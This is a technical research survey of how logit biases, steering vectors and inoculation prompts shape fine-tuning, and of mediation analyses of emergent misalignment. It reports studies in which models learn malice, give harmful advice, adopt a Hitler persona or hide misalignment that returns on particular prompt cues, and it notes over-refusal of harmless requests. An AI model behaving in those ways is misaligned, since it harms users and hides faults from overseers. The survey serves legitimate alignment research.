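Adding a bias to the logits suits traits that mostly consist of using certain words. Refusing is a fairly good example. *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) compares a model's logits before and after safety training and finds that they rise markedly for words that open a refusal, such as "Unfortunately". The paper treats this increase as a bias that ignores context, which would help explain why the model sometimes also refused harmless requests.

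The words that express malice, by contrast, depend on the subject. A malicious answer about politics might recommend spreading misinformation, while one about medicine might only recommend doubling the dose. A constant bias on "poison" would affect gardening advice and crime fiction as much as threats, and it would not target the advice to double the dose.

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, work out when a constant bias is enough. They add the bias to finished models and leave it there, so their results concern what it can express and not what weights learn beside it. They start from the ideal correction to the logits for a given reward, which usually depends on the prompt and on everything the model has written so far. A constant vector δ can reproduce it exactly when

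log Z(context, v) = δ(v) + c(context)

Here Z is the expected value of the exponentiated reward if the model picks token v next and then continues as usual. The term c adds the same amount to every logit, so it does not change the softmax output. The condition therefore requires the ratio of Z between any two tokens to be the same in every context.

Adding a bias to the logits is useful for formatting and for ending answers, but for little else. On a set of maths problems, a learned bias raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 30.3% to 33.1%, mainly by favouring digits, maths notation and the string that ends an answer. When the aim was shorter answers, a bias cut their average length from 941 tokens to 864, while a LoRA adapter trained with reinforcement learning cut it to 466. On Qwen3-4B, the bias made almost no difference to length.

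A bias of fixed size can do more if the tokens that receive it depend on the context. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) score each token by how much more common it is in, for example, polite text than in other text. At each step, they consider only the tokens that already have high probability and add the same amount to the logits of the highest-scoring ones. With the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the text matched the intended reading level 84.5% of the time, compared with 37.1% for prompting. For politeness, the figures were 77.2% and 56.7%. Base models follow instructions poorly, so prompting was a weak baseline.

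Toxicity, which is closer to malice, was harder. The judge rated only 38% of the texts meant to be toxic as toxic. DExperts, an older method that takes its bias from two other language models, reached 58%, but more of its toxic texts were supposed to be harmless.

### Biases that depend on the context

A vector in a middle layer doesn't have this problem. For a small strength ε, adding a vector v to the activations h changes the logits by approximately

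Δz ≈ ε · J(h) · v

where J(h) holds the derivatives of the logits with respect to those activations. The vector is the same everywhere, but J changes with the context, so the later layers turn one fixed direction into different word scores each time. A malice vector can favour "misinformation" in one answer and "double" in another. No layers come after the logits to do this translation, so a second model has to supply a new bias for each context.

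The second model can be a frozen copy of the first. The trainer runs the copy with and without a steering vector and uses the difference between the two sets of logits as the bias. Bhalla and colleagues derive a similar scheme for direct preference optimisation, a training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. They score an answer y to a prompt x by how much steering raises its probability:

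A(x, y) = log π₀(y | x, steered) − log π₀(y | x)

Here π₀ is the frozen original model. The loss for a pair with better answer y⁺ and worse answer y⁻ becomes

−log σ(β·Δ + λ·[A(x, y⁺) − A(x, y⁻)])

where σ is the logistic function, β and λ set the strengths, and Δ measures how far training has moved the model toward the better answer. If steering toward flattery already explains why people preferred y⁺, the bracket is large, the loss is small, and there is little pressure on the weights to become more flattering. The arithmetic is the same as in the example with two words, except that the bias applies to whole answers.

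The vector enters a hidden layer of the frozen copy. It never passes through the trained weights, so for those weights the intervention is at the output.

### Product-of-experts training

Researchers in language processing developed the method of adding a second model's bias to the logits during training well before anyone used steering vectors during fine-tuning. They wanted to stop classifiers from learning shortcuts. In natural language inference, for instance, a model decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In the standard datasets, hypotheses with words like "nobody" often contradict the premise, so a model can do surprisingly well without reading the premise.

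Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, first train a simple model that sees only the shortcut. They then freeze it and train the main model on the combined prediction

p̂ = softmax(log p + log b)

where p holds the main model's probabilities and b the simple model's. Adding logarithms multiplies the probabilities, which gives the method its name, product of experts. The term log b is a logit bias that changes with each example, and at test time the main model works without it.

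The justification comes from Bayes' rule. If the shortcut and the rest of the example are independent once we know the label, then

P(label | example) ∝ P(label | rest) · P(label | shortcut) / P(label)

The simple model supplies the factor for the shortcut, which should leave the main model to learn from the rest.

*End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) uses the same product and writes out its gradient. The gradient is zero when the simple model is certain of the right label, so the main model learns nothing from that example. If the simple model gives every label the same probability, the gradient is the same as in ordinary training.

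Both teams had to know the shortcut in advance. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Others' Mistakes*, avoided this by using a small language model as the second model. It had 4 million parameters and was trained on the same data as the main model, which had 110 million. The small model learned the known shortcuts without anyone specifying them. Of 1,000 training examples that it got confidently wrong, it had labelled 46% as contradictions, and nearly all of those had a negation in the hypothesis.

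The table compares ordinary training with product-of-experts training, both on tests where the shortcut fails and on ordinary tests. Word overlap is the shortcut of predicting that a premise implies any hypothesis made of the same words.

| Team | Shortcut | Test where it fails | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark and colleagues | An added token that usually gives away the label | 69.4 → 76.3 | 86.5 → 81.3 |
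| Clark and colleagues | Word overlap | 62.4 → 67.9 | 84.2 → 83.0 |
| Clark and colleagues | Picking sentences that resemble the question | 42.5 → 47.2 | 80.6 → 78.6 |
| Clark and colleagues | Guessing by type of name, tested on places | 41.2 → 44.4 | 59.3 → 60.0 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Clues in the hypothesis, with an older model | 68.9 → 73.7 | 84.2 → 80.4 |
| Sanh and colleagues | Not specified, tested on word overlap | 62.4 → 68.8 | 84.5 → 81.4 |

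The method helped wherever the shortcut failed, but it usually reduced accuracy on ordinary tests. This drop is unsurprising, since shortcuts help on data that resembles the training set.

#### Getting the strength right

Overshoot also occurred in these experiments. When the second model had 41 million parameters, about ten times as many as before, the main model seemed to contradict the word-overlap shortcut instead of ignoring it. It got 97% of the examples right where word overlap was misleading, but only 3% where it was a good guide. On the ordinary test its accuracy was 28%, worse than guessing among three labels. Sanh and colleagues explain that a stronger second model gets most of the data right, so the main model learns mostly from the examples the second model gets wrong.

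Clark and colleagues deliberately produced a subtler failure. At the start of each hypothesis they put a token that usually revealed the label, and at the end a marker that showed whether the token was reliable. The simple model received only the first token. When the marker showed that the token was random, the main model should have given the indicated label a probability of about 33%, but it gave 22.5%. It had learned from the marker when the simple model was likely to be wrong, and it subtracted the expected bias from its own output.

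No weight receives the bias b, but the main model can still learn to compensate for it. When b comes from a second model, it depends on the input, which the main model also receives. The main model can therefore learn to predict b and cancel it, and the cancellation remains after the trainer removes b. A constant bias has no such pattern to learn, though the model can still overshoot by lowering the logits of the favoured words everywhere.

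One remedy is to let the main model decide how far to trust the second one:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) · log b)

With the learned factor g(x), the probability in the same test was 34.5%, close to the right value. The factor also helped in answering questions about images, where the shortcut was to guess from the type of question. It raised accuracy on questions with unfamiliar answers to 48.7%, compared with 39.2% after ordinary training and 39.9% with the plain product. In other tasks, the main model learned a g(x) close to zero and went back to using the shortcut. Clark's team added a penalty to prevent this and got even higher scores, but those scores are less reliable because the team chose the penalty's strength on the test set.

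#### Reweighting examples instead

A trainer can also use the second model to weight each example's loss. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues multiply the loss by (1 − b)², where b is now the probability that the simple model gives the correct label. This weight is never negative, so it can reduce what the main model learns from an example but can't reverse it. On the word-overlap test, reweighting scored 69.3% and the product 66.3%, both up from 61.9%. On a fact-checking test with the shortcuts removed, the product scored higher, with 66.3% against 64.0% for reweighting, both up from 56.5%. So a method can work well without reversing the gradient on any example, though the team didn't match the strengths of the two methods.

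*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) gives less weight to examples on which a model that reads only the hypothesis is confident. It uses the older name for this kind of reweighting but adds nothing to the logits. Accuracy on the ordinary test fell only from 89.3% to 89.1%, while agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.9% to 45.0%. The fall in agreement is hard to interpret because the paper gives the hypothesis-only model's accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another.

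### Attention, depth and the missing comparison

In *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) extend the product of experts from the outputs into the network. They argue that the logits hold too little information to correct the attention in lower layers. This is plausible for a classifier with three labels, where a logit bias can change only a few numbers per example, but less convincing for a language model, which has a logit for every token in its vocabulary.

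Their main model and biased model share most of their weights but have separate attention. During training, the main model uses a mixture of 90% of its own attention and 10% of the biased model's, and at test time it uses only its own. Multiplying the two models' distributions works at the outputs, but when the researchers did this with attention, training became unstable and failed, so they averaged the distributions instead.

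The closest earlier method combines the two models' predictions but has no correction to attention:

| Test | Ordinary training | Without attention correction | With attention correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | 60.2 | 71.2 | 73.1 |
| Fact checking, shortcuts removed | 57.7 | 63.8 | 68.7 |
| Ordinary inference | 84.8 | 83.2 | 79.6 |
| Ordinary fact checking | 87.0 | 86.9 | 79.2 |

These results don't show that attention is a better site than the logits. Wang and colleagues keep the product at the outputs and add a second intervention, and the extra gains come with larger losses on the ordinary tests. A stronger bias at the logits might have produced the same trade-off. They also took the figures for the earlier method from its original paper, so the two methods differ in other details of training.

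Depth matters in a different way in *DeNetDM* (Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues, 2024), a study of image classifiers. The researchers train a deep and a shallow branch together, add their features and pass the sum to a shared classifier. In one dataset, each handwritten digit usually has its own colour. The deep branch tends to learn the colour and the shallow branch the shape. The researchers then use both branches to train a third network that relies on shape. If the shared classifier is linear, adding the features is the same as adding the logits, so this is another product of experts at the output. The experiment varies the depth of the biased branch but not the place where the branches meet.

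The nearest recent comparison in language models is by Bhalla and colleagues, who tried to stop preference training from weakening the safeguards of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. One method changed the loss by subtracting a score for the unwanted concept from the training reward. It was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. Steering did less well, and inoculation prompts helped so inconsistently that the team left them out of the results.

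In their first version of steering, they steered on the preferred answers, and after training the refusal vector had less influence on the model than before. Layers after the steering site can learn to respond less to the vector, whereas a bias at the logits has no later layers that could do this. Steering on the rejected answers instead worked better and preserved more of the vector's influence. But the team didn't match the strength of the steering to the strength of the reward change, so these results can't separate the effect of the site from the effect of strength.

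No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have trained one language model with a logit bias and another with an activation vector of matched strength. Grant and colleagues compared prompts with vectors, and Riché and colleagues compared both with frozen adapters, but neither team appears to have included a logit bias.

Such an experiment would be fairly easy to set up. One model would train with a malice vector in a middle layer. The other would train with a logit bias from a frozen copy, equal to the copy's logits with the vector minus its logits without it. Before the first update, the two models would give every token the same probability, so their errors at the output would be identical. The two interventions would therefore start out equally strong, without an arbitrary common unit to compare them. From then on, the later layers of the first model could adapt to the vector, while the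 second model would have to compensate for a bias that none of its layers receives. With LoRA, the frozen copy is the same network with its adapter switched off, so the experiment would add two forward passes per batch and need hardly any more memory for weights.

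## Mediation analysis: what carries the effect

Training one model with a vector and another with a matching logit bias would show whether the site matters, but not what inside the network makes the difference. Researchers use mediation analysis to find that out. It splits the effect of a cause into the part that passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator, and the part that doesn't.

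Let the cause X be absent (0) or present (1), and let M(0) and M(1) be the values that the mediator then takes. If Y(x, m) is the outcome for a given cause and mediator, then

total effect = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0))

A researcher measures the indirect effect by leaving the cause out but setting the mediator to the value it would have had with the cause present. They measure the direct effect by introducing the cause while holding the mediator at the value it has without the cause.

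For example, suppose a cause X affects an outcome Y partly through a mediator M, with M = 2X and Y = 3M + X. Raising X from 0 to 1 raises Y from 0 to 7, of which 6 passes through M and 1 doesn't. If Y also includes an interaction term, so that Y = 3M + X + MX, the total effect rises to 9. The indirect and direct effects are still 6 and 1, because the extra term is zero unless both X and M are present. M's share is now ambiguous, since setting M to 2 while X stays at 0 produces 6 of the 9, but setting M to 0 while X is 1 removes 8. Neural networks are full of such interactions, so a statement like "30% of the effect runs through M" depends on how the share is measured.

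In medicine or economics, researchers usually have to estimate these quantities statistically because they can't set the mediator directly. The standard way to set it in a neural network is activation patching. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy one internal value from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue from there.

*Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The researchers ask a model "What is time?" twice, once with an instruction to answer in verse and once with an instruction to answer in prose. They then copy the output of a single attention head (one of several units that make up a layer's attention part) from the verse run into the prose run. If verse becomes more likely, that head carries some of the instruction's effect.

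Researchers can apply the same idea to three quite different effects:

| Effect to explain | What differs between the two runs | What the researcher swaps or changes |
|---|---|---|
| A behaviour of a finished model | The input | Activations |
| What fine-tuning did to a model | The weights | Activations |
| What an intervention on training did | The training procedure | Something inside the training process |

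An answer for one row may not hold for another. For example, an attention head might carry the instruction to write verse in a finished model even if fine-tuning on poems doesn't change that head.

### A behaviour in a finished model

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used patching to decide where to steer. They worked with three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters and three tasks, which were making a model refuse, making it less sycophantic and making it write in verse. For every attention head they computed

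log P(verse answer | prose prompt, head patched) − log P(prose answer | prose prompt, head patched)

Strictly, calculating an indirect effect also requires subtracting the same quantity measured without the patch, but that number is identical for every head, so omitting it doesn't change their ranking. The researchers then steered only the highest-ranked heads. For comparison, they also tried steering heads chosen at random, or the heads whose activity best let a simple classifier (a linear probe) tell the two kinds of answer apart. A probe finds heads whose activity correlates with the behaviour, whether or not they help to cause it.

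These are the success rates for Qwen-14B, averaged over many steering strengths and numbers of heads:

| Task and steering method | Heads chosen by patching | By probes | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, adding a difference vector | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Refusal, overwriting with an average | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Less sycophancy, adding a difference vector | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Less sycophancy, overwriting with an average | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
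| Verse, adding a difference vector | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Verse, overwriting with an average | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Patching usually finds better heads than probes do. The last row is a clear exception, and in OLMo-13B, another of the models, probes were slightly ahead on refusal with a difference vector (0.58 against 0.55). So even when a model's weights are fixed, the best place to intervene depends partly on the kind of intervention.

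### What fine-tuning changed

To study fine-tuning, researchers run the original and fine-tuned models on the same input and copy activations from one into the other. In *Specialist Mediators*, Asiaee (2026) did this with Pythia-410M, a small open model, after fine-tuning it on several subjects. Fine-tuning raised the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Copying the activations of just five components (attention heads or feed-forward blocks) from the fine-tuned model into the original recovered more than 90% of that gain on general knowledge questions and on biomedical ones.

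Asiaee also points out a problem with adding up such effects. Suppose component u feeds only into component v, and v determines the output. Patching either one alone recovers the whole effect, so their scores add up to 200%, because both measure the same signal at different points. The residual stream passes signals through every layer in this way, so layer-by-layer scores can be used to rank layers but not to divide the effect among them.

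#### The text before the question

Zhao and colleagues report the most striking patching result for emergent misalignment, which led to their training penalty on the fixed text before the question. They trained models on bad financial advice. When a misaligned model answered a question, they replaced its keys and values for that fixed text, in every layer, with those of the original model. They left the weights and everything the model computed from the question itself unchanged.

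Patching the prefix raised the alignment score on general questions from 40.8 to 90.4 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 39.7 to 86.5 in Qwen2.5-7B. Patching the same number of tokens within the question helped less, and less consistently. Patching the prefix also raised Llama's score on finance questions from 22.8 to 70.0, so in that model the prefix carried much of the narrow behaviour as well as its spread to general questions. Qwen's gain on finance was smaller.

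The researchers also patched the prefix's residual stream one layer at a time. Patching worked best at layer 10 in Llama, with a score of 78.7, and at layer 9 in Qwen, with 65.6. A peak somewhere in the middle makes sense. If the patch is early, the fine-tuned layers after it can reintroduce the misalignment into the prefix. If it is late, the question and answer tokens have already attended to the unpatched prefix in earlier layers.

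Fine-tuning apparently uses whatever text the training examples share, though, rather than the prefix in particular. In Qwen3-8B, patching the prefix had no effect, while patching the fixed tokens after the question restored alignment. When Zhao and colleagues removed the prefix during training, emergent misalignment could still appear, and it too seemed to move to the tokens after the question.

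*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found something similar without any chat prefix. It compared the activations of 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with those of their originals on the first five tokens of random web text. Adding the average difference to a fine-tuned model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data, even in reply to unrelated requests. Removing the difference made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data and better at predicting other text. Both results suggest that the model applies a nearly constant shift whatever the subject, much like a steering vector.

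#### Sufficient or necessary

Zhao's patch shows that the misaligned models needed the altered prefix, but not that the prefix would be enough to misalign a normal model. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested both directions on 12 behaviours in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They had the original model answer while reading the fine-tuned model's keys and values, and the fine-tuned model answer while reading the original's.

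Habits and attitudes mostly transferred with the keys and values. The original model answered in German, refused harmless requests or flattered the user when it used the fine-tuned model's keys and values, and the fine-tuned models mostly lost these behaviours when they used the original's. Misalignment from bad medical advice is a typical example. In Qwen2.5-7B, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time and the original 0.0%, but the original reached 4.8% with the fine-tuned model's keys and values for both the prompt and the answer so far. Skills such as extracting records into a fixed data format or converting Georgian spelling into sounds hardly transferred, and depended mainly on using the fine-tuned weights while the model wrote its answer.

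Loos and Eberle suggest that for habits and attitudes, an adapter may act like a steering vector that the model has learned to write into its own prompt. If so, interventions such as preventative steering may protect a model partly because the adapter no longer has to write malice into the prompt. Patching the keys and values of steered and inoculated models would test this directly.

With higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, the models relied less on the stored keys and values, so the clear division between habits and skills may partly reflect the use of LoRA at lower learning rates.

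### What carries the protection

Patching a finished model can't show how steering or prompting changed the training that produced it. That requires intervening on the training signal, which Grant and colleagues did by editing the activation gradient along the malice direction. They tried three edits, one of which was to remove the gradient's component along that direction, the experiment mentioned earlier in connection with prompts.

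Let g be the negative activation gradient for one token, v the malice direction scaled to length 1, and s = g·v the amount of push toward malice. The researchers replaced g with one of these:

- forced down: g − s·v − |s|·v
- forced up: g − s·v + |s|·v
- removed: g − s·v

Forcing down leaves a token alone if its push already points away from malice, and flips the push if it doesn't. Forcing up does the reverse. They applied the edit at every token and at the output of all 28 layers, through one pass over the malicious data. The malice scores afterwards were:

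| Training | Gradient unchanged | Forced down | Forced up | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| With steering | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| With three inoculation prompts | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the component up also made a model malicious, with a score of 97.7, even when all its training data was harmless. The same interventions along a random direction left the unprotected model's score between 90.2 and 91.8, so the effect depends on the direction.

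Forcing the component down prevents almost all the malice, while removing it prevents almost none, probably because forcing creates a far stronger push than the data does. Suppose the pushes at four tokens are +3, −2, +1 and −1, which nearly cancel and add up to +1. Forcing them all down changes the total to −7, and forcing them all up changes it to +7. Removing them changes it to 0, which is close to the original total. The forced runs therefore show what a strong and consistent push along this direction can do, but removal is the better guide to how much of the protection normally depends on the direction.

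#### About 30% for steering

Protection is the unprotected score minus the protected one. With the gradient unchanged, steering gives

90.0 − 23.6 = 66.4 points

and with the malice component removed from both runs, it gives

89.6 − 43.2 = 46.4 points

Removal reduces the effect of steering by about 30%, from 66.4 to 46.4 points, and the effect of the prompts by about 0.3%, from 88.8 to 88.5 points.

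This is decent evidence that steering and prompting work differently inside the network, but the 30% figure is rough. The standard errors Grant and colleagues report for the four scores put it between about 20% and 40%, before allowing for differences between training runs. Edits along a random direction, which should do nothing, moved the steered model's score by up to 7.4 points.

The figure also covers only the first pass through the data. This matters a lot for the prompts, because their protection was nearly complete after one pass and much weaker after three. The malice direction might be involved in that weakening even if it isn't involved in the early protection.

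Another problem is that the score can't go below zero. At a score of 1.2, the prompts may have been giving more protection than was needed to keep it that low, in which case losing some wouldn't change the score. Repeating the test with ten prompts, which protect only weakly, would be more informative.

The remaining 70% of steering's protection doesn't have to come through a single other route either. As in the example with the extra term MX, removing one component measures its contribution while everything else is in place, and other components may partly compensate for its absence. Removing the push toward malice from the gradient also doesn't prevent the activations from shifting along that direction, because they change only through the shared weights.

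Lost coherence is a problem for the forced runs but not for the 30%. Forcing the component up cut the unprotected model's coherence from 89.4 to 31.0, and on harmless data it ended at 47.5. With the component removed, coherence stayed at 89.5 without protection, 88.7 with steering and 97.9 with prompts.

On malicious data, forcing the component up overrode both methods, as the table shows. But on harmless data, malice peaked at 98.4 without protection, 73.6 with the prompts, and only 1.0 with steering. All three runs included the forced push along the malice direction, so something else in the gradient must have held malice back under steering. The most likely explanation is overshoot in other directions, since harmless text contains none of the malice that the vector adds.

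### Traces of malice in models that behave well

Mediators could also help settle whether inoculation prevents a trait or only hides it, since a hidden trait might leave a trace in the activations. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that a single persona direction mediates emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5 models, and that they could transplant it from one model into another. Researchers could look for a direction like that in a model whose answers seem fine.

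An informal experiment posted online in August 2026 did this with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and bad medical advice. The direction was the misaligned model's mean activation at layer 24 minus the original model's. Removing it from the misaligned model cut misaligned answers from 24.9% to 3.9%, while removing a random direction only cut them to 21.1%. The experimenter then measured how far inoculated models had moved along the direction, first without their training prompt and then with it. On the scale below, 0 is the unprotected model and 1 is a model trained on correct medical advice:

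| Prompt during training | Misaligned answers without the prompt | Position without the prompt | Position with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 0 | – |
| A request to be malicious | 3.6% | 1.84 | 0.50 |
| Neutral facts | 14.3% | 1.52 | 0.53 |
| 2,500 paraphrases of the malicious request | 16.7% | 1.32 | 0.52 |

Without their prompts, all three inoculated models have activations that look at least as clean as those of the model trained on correct advice. With the prompts restored, their activations move about halfway to those of the unprotected model. A malicious prompt shifts any model's activations, so the experimenter subtracted the shift that the same prompt caused in a reference model. The remaining shift looks like conditional learning, and it was about as large for prompts that stated neutral facts as for prompts that asked the model to be malicious.

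The choice of reference matters a lot here. The model trained on correct advice gave misaligned answers only 4.0% of the time, yet it had moved 61% of the way from the original model to the misaligned one. Much of what the direction measures must therefore be the general effect of medical fine-tuning.

A more serious gap is that the experimenter removed the direction only from the unprotected model, so the result doesn't show whether the direction carries any misbehaviour in the inoculated models. An attempt to test this by adding the direction at increasing strength failed because the answers became incoherent. Position alone can also mislead, since Grant's steered model was further from malice than the original model and still scored 33.3. The experiment covers only one model, one dataset and one small adapter.

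*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* suggests, by contrast, that only part of the protection depends on the prompt being absent. In models with 6.9 billion parameters, a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less. Prompts that asked for the trait protected better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained when the prompt was present. If the models had only learned to misbehave when prompted, bringing back the prompt should have removed all of the protection.

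Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, studied which prompts bring back the hidden trait. They measured how closely each test prompt's activations resembled the average activations from inoculated training. In Qwen2.5-7B, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. For the capital-letters trait, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text.

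The correlations were strongest at layer 16 of 28 for misalignment and at layer 27 for capitals, so the two traits seem most visible at different depths. But the researchers picked those layers because the correlations were highest there, and they say they haven't shown mediation. A prompt might change the activations and the behaviour through separate routes. To rule that out, someone would have to patch the activations from a prompt that triggers misalignment into a run with a harmless prompt and check whether misalignment appears.

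### Is the best place to steer also the best place to train?

The part of a finished model that carries a trait may not be the best place to intervene during training, judging by an older result on editing facts. Causal tracing locates a fact by corrupting the input and then restoring the original activations at one place at a time, to see where this brings back the right answer. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) tested whether the layers found this way are the best ones to edit for replacing the fact. It found that tracing gave no insight into which layer to edit, and that edits worked well in layers where the fact did not seem to be stored.

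Patching and editing differ in what they require. A patch only has to supply the right activations once, whereas an edit or an adapter has to produce them from new weights, for every relevant input. Asiaee turns this into a bound:

loss of local adapter ≤ loss of fully fine-tuned model + K·(δ + ε)

Here δ is how far the patched model's outputs are from the fine-tuned model's, ε is how far the best local adapter's outputs are from the patched model's, and K is a constant that depends on the loss. Good localisation makes δ small but gives no information about ε. When Asiaee trained adapters of exactly the same size in different places, their performance did not depend only on whether they were near the components that patching had identified.

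Even for steering a finished model, there may be no single best layer. *Where to Steer* (2026) found that the best layer for a steering vector varies by input, and trained a small predictor to choose the layer for each prompt. Anyone who adds one vector at one layer throughout fine-tuning therefore has to accept a layer that isn't the best for every input.

Temporary interventions during training add a further complication because the weights adapt to them, including weights before the point of intervention. So intervening at a given layer could work well for producing malice but poorly for preventing it, or the reverse.

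Results from Qwen3-4B show that a vector's steering effect can differ widely from the protection it gives during training. The pirate vector protected this model well without eliciting pirate speech beforehand. The malice vector made the untrained model fairly malicious, with a score of 42.8, but when Grant and colleagues used it during training, the final score was still 42.2. The traits and strengths differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it does mean that success at steering a finished model is an unreliable guide to protection. The obvious test would be to train with the same trait vector at several layers, matched for their effect on the training text, and compare how the layers rank on final score with how they rank on steering.

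The best evidence that localisation can help comes from Zhao and colleagues. They used patching to identify tokens, and a training penalty on those tokens limited the spread of misalignment in Llama, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3-8B. In the experiment with very short factual answers, patching the prefix after ordinary training lengthened general answers to 253 words, compared with 187 for the penalty. However, the penalty, like the patch, holds the prefix close to its original state. It applies throughout training and leaves nothing to remove afterwards, so its success is little evidence about where to add a vector that will later be removed.

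Training can also get around an intervention in a well-chosen place. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalised internal features linked to misalignment at layer 20 while a model trained on financial data. After two passes through the data, about 32% of its answers were misaligned anyway. Copying the original model's prefix activations into this model reduced misalignment more at layers before layer 20 than at layer 20 or later. The returning misalignment therefore seems to depend on changes that training made before layer 20. However, copying activations at an earlier layer also resets the input to more of the layers above it, which alone would tend to make the effect larger.

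## What the model does after the intervention is removed

Three tests matter after the trainer removes the prompt, vector or bias: whether the unwanted trait is gone on ordinary inputs, whether the model still has the wanted trait, and whether the unwanted trait returns when the input contains a cue from training.

The first test is too easy on its own because, as Riché and colleagues point out, a trainer could pass it by setting the learning rate to zero. A model can also pass the first two tests and fail the third if it has learned the unwanted trait but shows it only in a context like the one it was trained in.

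### Conditional learning

Suppose every training answer is in French and in capitals, and every prompt contains an instruction to write in capitals. The trainer hopes the model will learn to write French everywhere and use capitals only when instructed. But the data fits two other rules equally well: do both everywhere, or do both only when instructed to use capitals. Which rule the model learns depends on which is easiest to learn by gradient descent.

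An informal study posted online in 2026 examined how much of inoculation prompting's success comes from conditional learning. It repeated seven set-ups from the two original papers and added two controls. One was a fixed but irrelevant prompt, such as a fact about Venus. If that also suppresses a trait, the suppression can't come from asking for the trait. The other control replaced the inoculation prompt with many paraphrases, thousands in most set-ups. These still ask for the trait but give the model no fixed wording to use as a cue.

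The table gives the experimenters' own verdicts on how strong the evidence was:

| Training data | Irrelevant prompts suppress traits | A fixed inoculation prompt weakens the wanted trait too | Paraphrasing restores the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles, such as French and playful | strong | strong | strong |
| Spanish in capitals | no | strong | strong |
| Bad medical advice | moderate | strong | strong |
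| Insecure code | moderate | strong | strong |
| Cheating at simple tasks | moderate | strong | strong |
| Code that games a test | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Persuasive but toxic Reddit replies | moderate | moderate | inconclusive |

For the pairs of styles, paraphrasing brought back most of the wanted trait and only a little of the unwanted one. The tradeoff was usually worse in other cases. On the cheating data, paraphrasing removed most of the protection against emergent misalignment. Models trained on insecure code or cheating under Qwen's default system prompt were less misaligned when tested with a different but equally bland one, "You are a helpful assistant."

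This seems to conflict with Grant and colleagues' finding that neutral prompts left nearly all of the malice in place. To reconcile the results, one of the experimenters suggested that conditional learning may first weaken the traits furthest from the training data. Emergent misalignment is such a trait, whereas Grant's team tested for the same malice they had trained into the model. Nobody has properly tested this explanation. The seven set-ups also used fairly weak models and one training run per result.

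The experimenters also found that if an inoculation prompt asks for everything the data shows, the model learns very little, because with that prompt it already fits the data. For example, a prompt that asks for harmful medical advice, used on a dataset of harmful medical advice, can look selective when it has mostly prevented learning altogether. They concluded that conditional learning explains part of the effect of inoculation prompting, that the size of this part varies a lot between set-ups, and that a good inoculation prompt mainly does something more selective.

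### Which cues bring the trait back

If a model has learned a trait conditionally, restoring the training prompt should bring the trait back, and Kwon and colleagues found that it did. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five kinds of bad advice with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." On average, the five resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt restored.

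In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that harmless prompts can also bring back misaligned answers, and a developer would be much less likely to anticipate these than a request for malice. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the same malicious prompt. When later given the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", the model gave misaligned answers, while the original model and one trained on secure code did not.

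One of their datasets combines 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers match Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions share an unusual formatting instruction. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when that formatting was present. The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". One still showed the persona without the prompt, and they set it aside. Most of the other nine almost never showed it without the prompt, but when the prompt was restored they gave the name nearly every time, more often than after ordinary training. The prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the training run.

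A different inoculation prompt on the same data worked much better. It suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to the original brought it back. So the range of cues that bring back the persona depends heavily on the inoculation prompt's wording, in ways that nobody can yet predict.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tries to avoid the vagueness of ordinary language by teaching the model a special token, meaning roughly "quarantine", before fine-tuning and then using that token in the inoculation prompts. Negating the prompt or replacing the token with English synonyms still often brought out misaligned behaviour, though the rate varied widely between runs.

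#### Less surprising data

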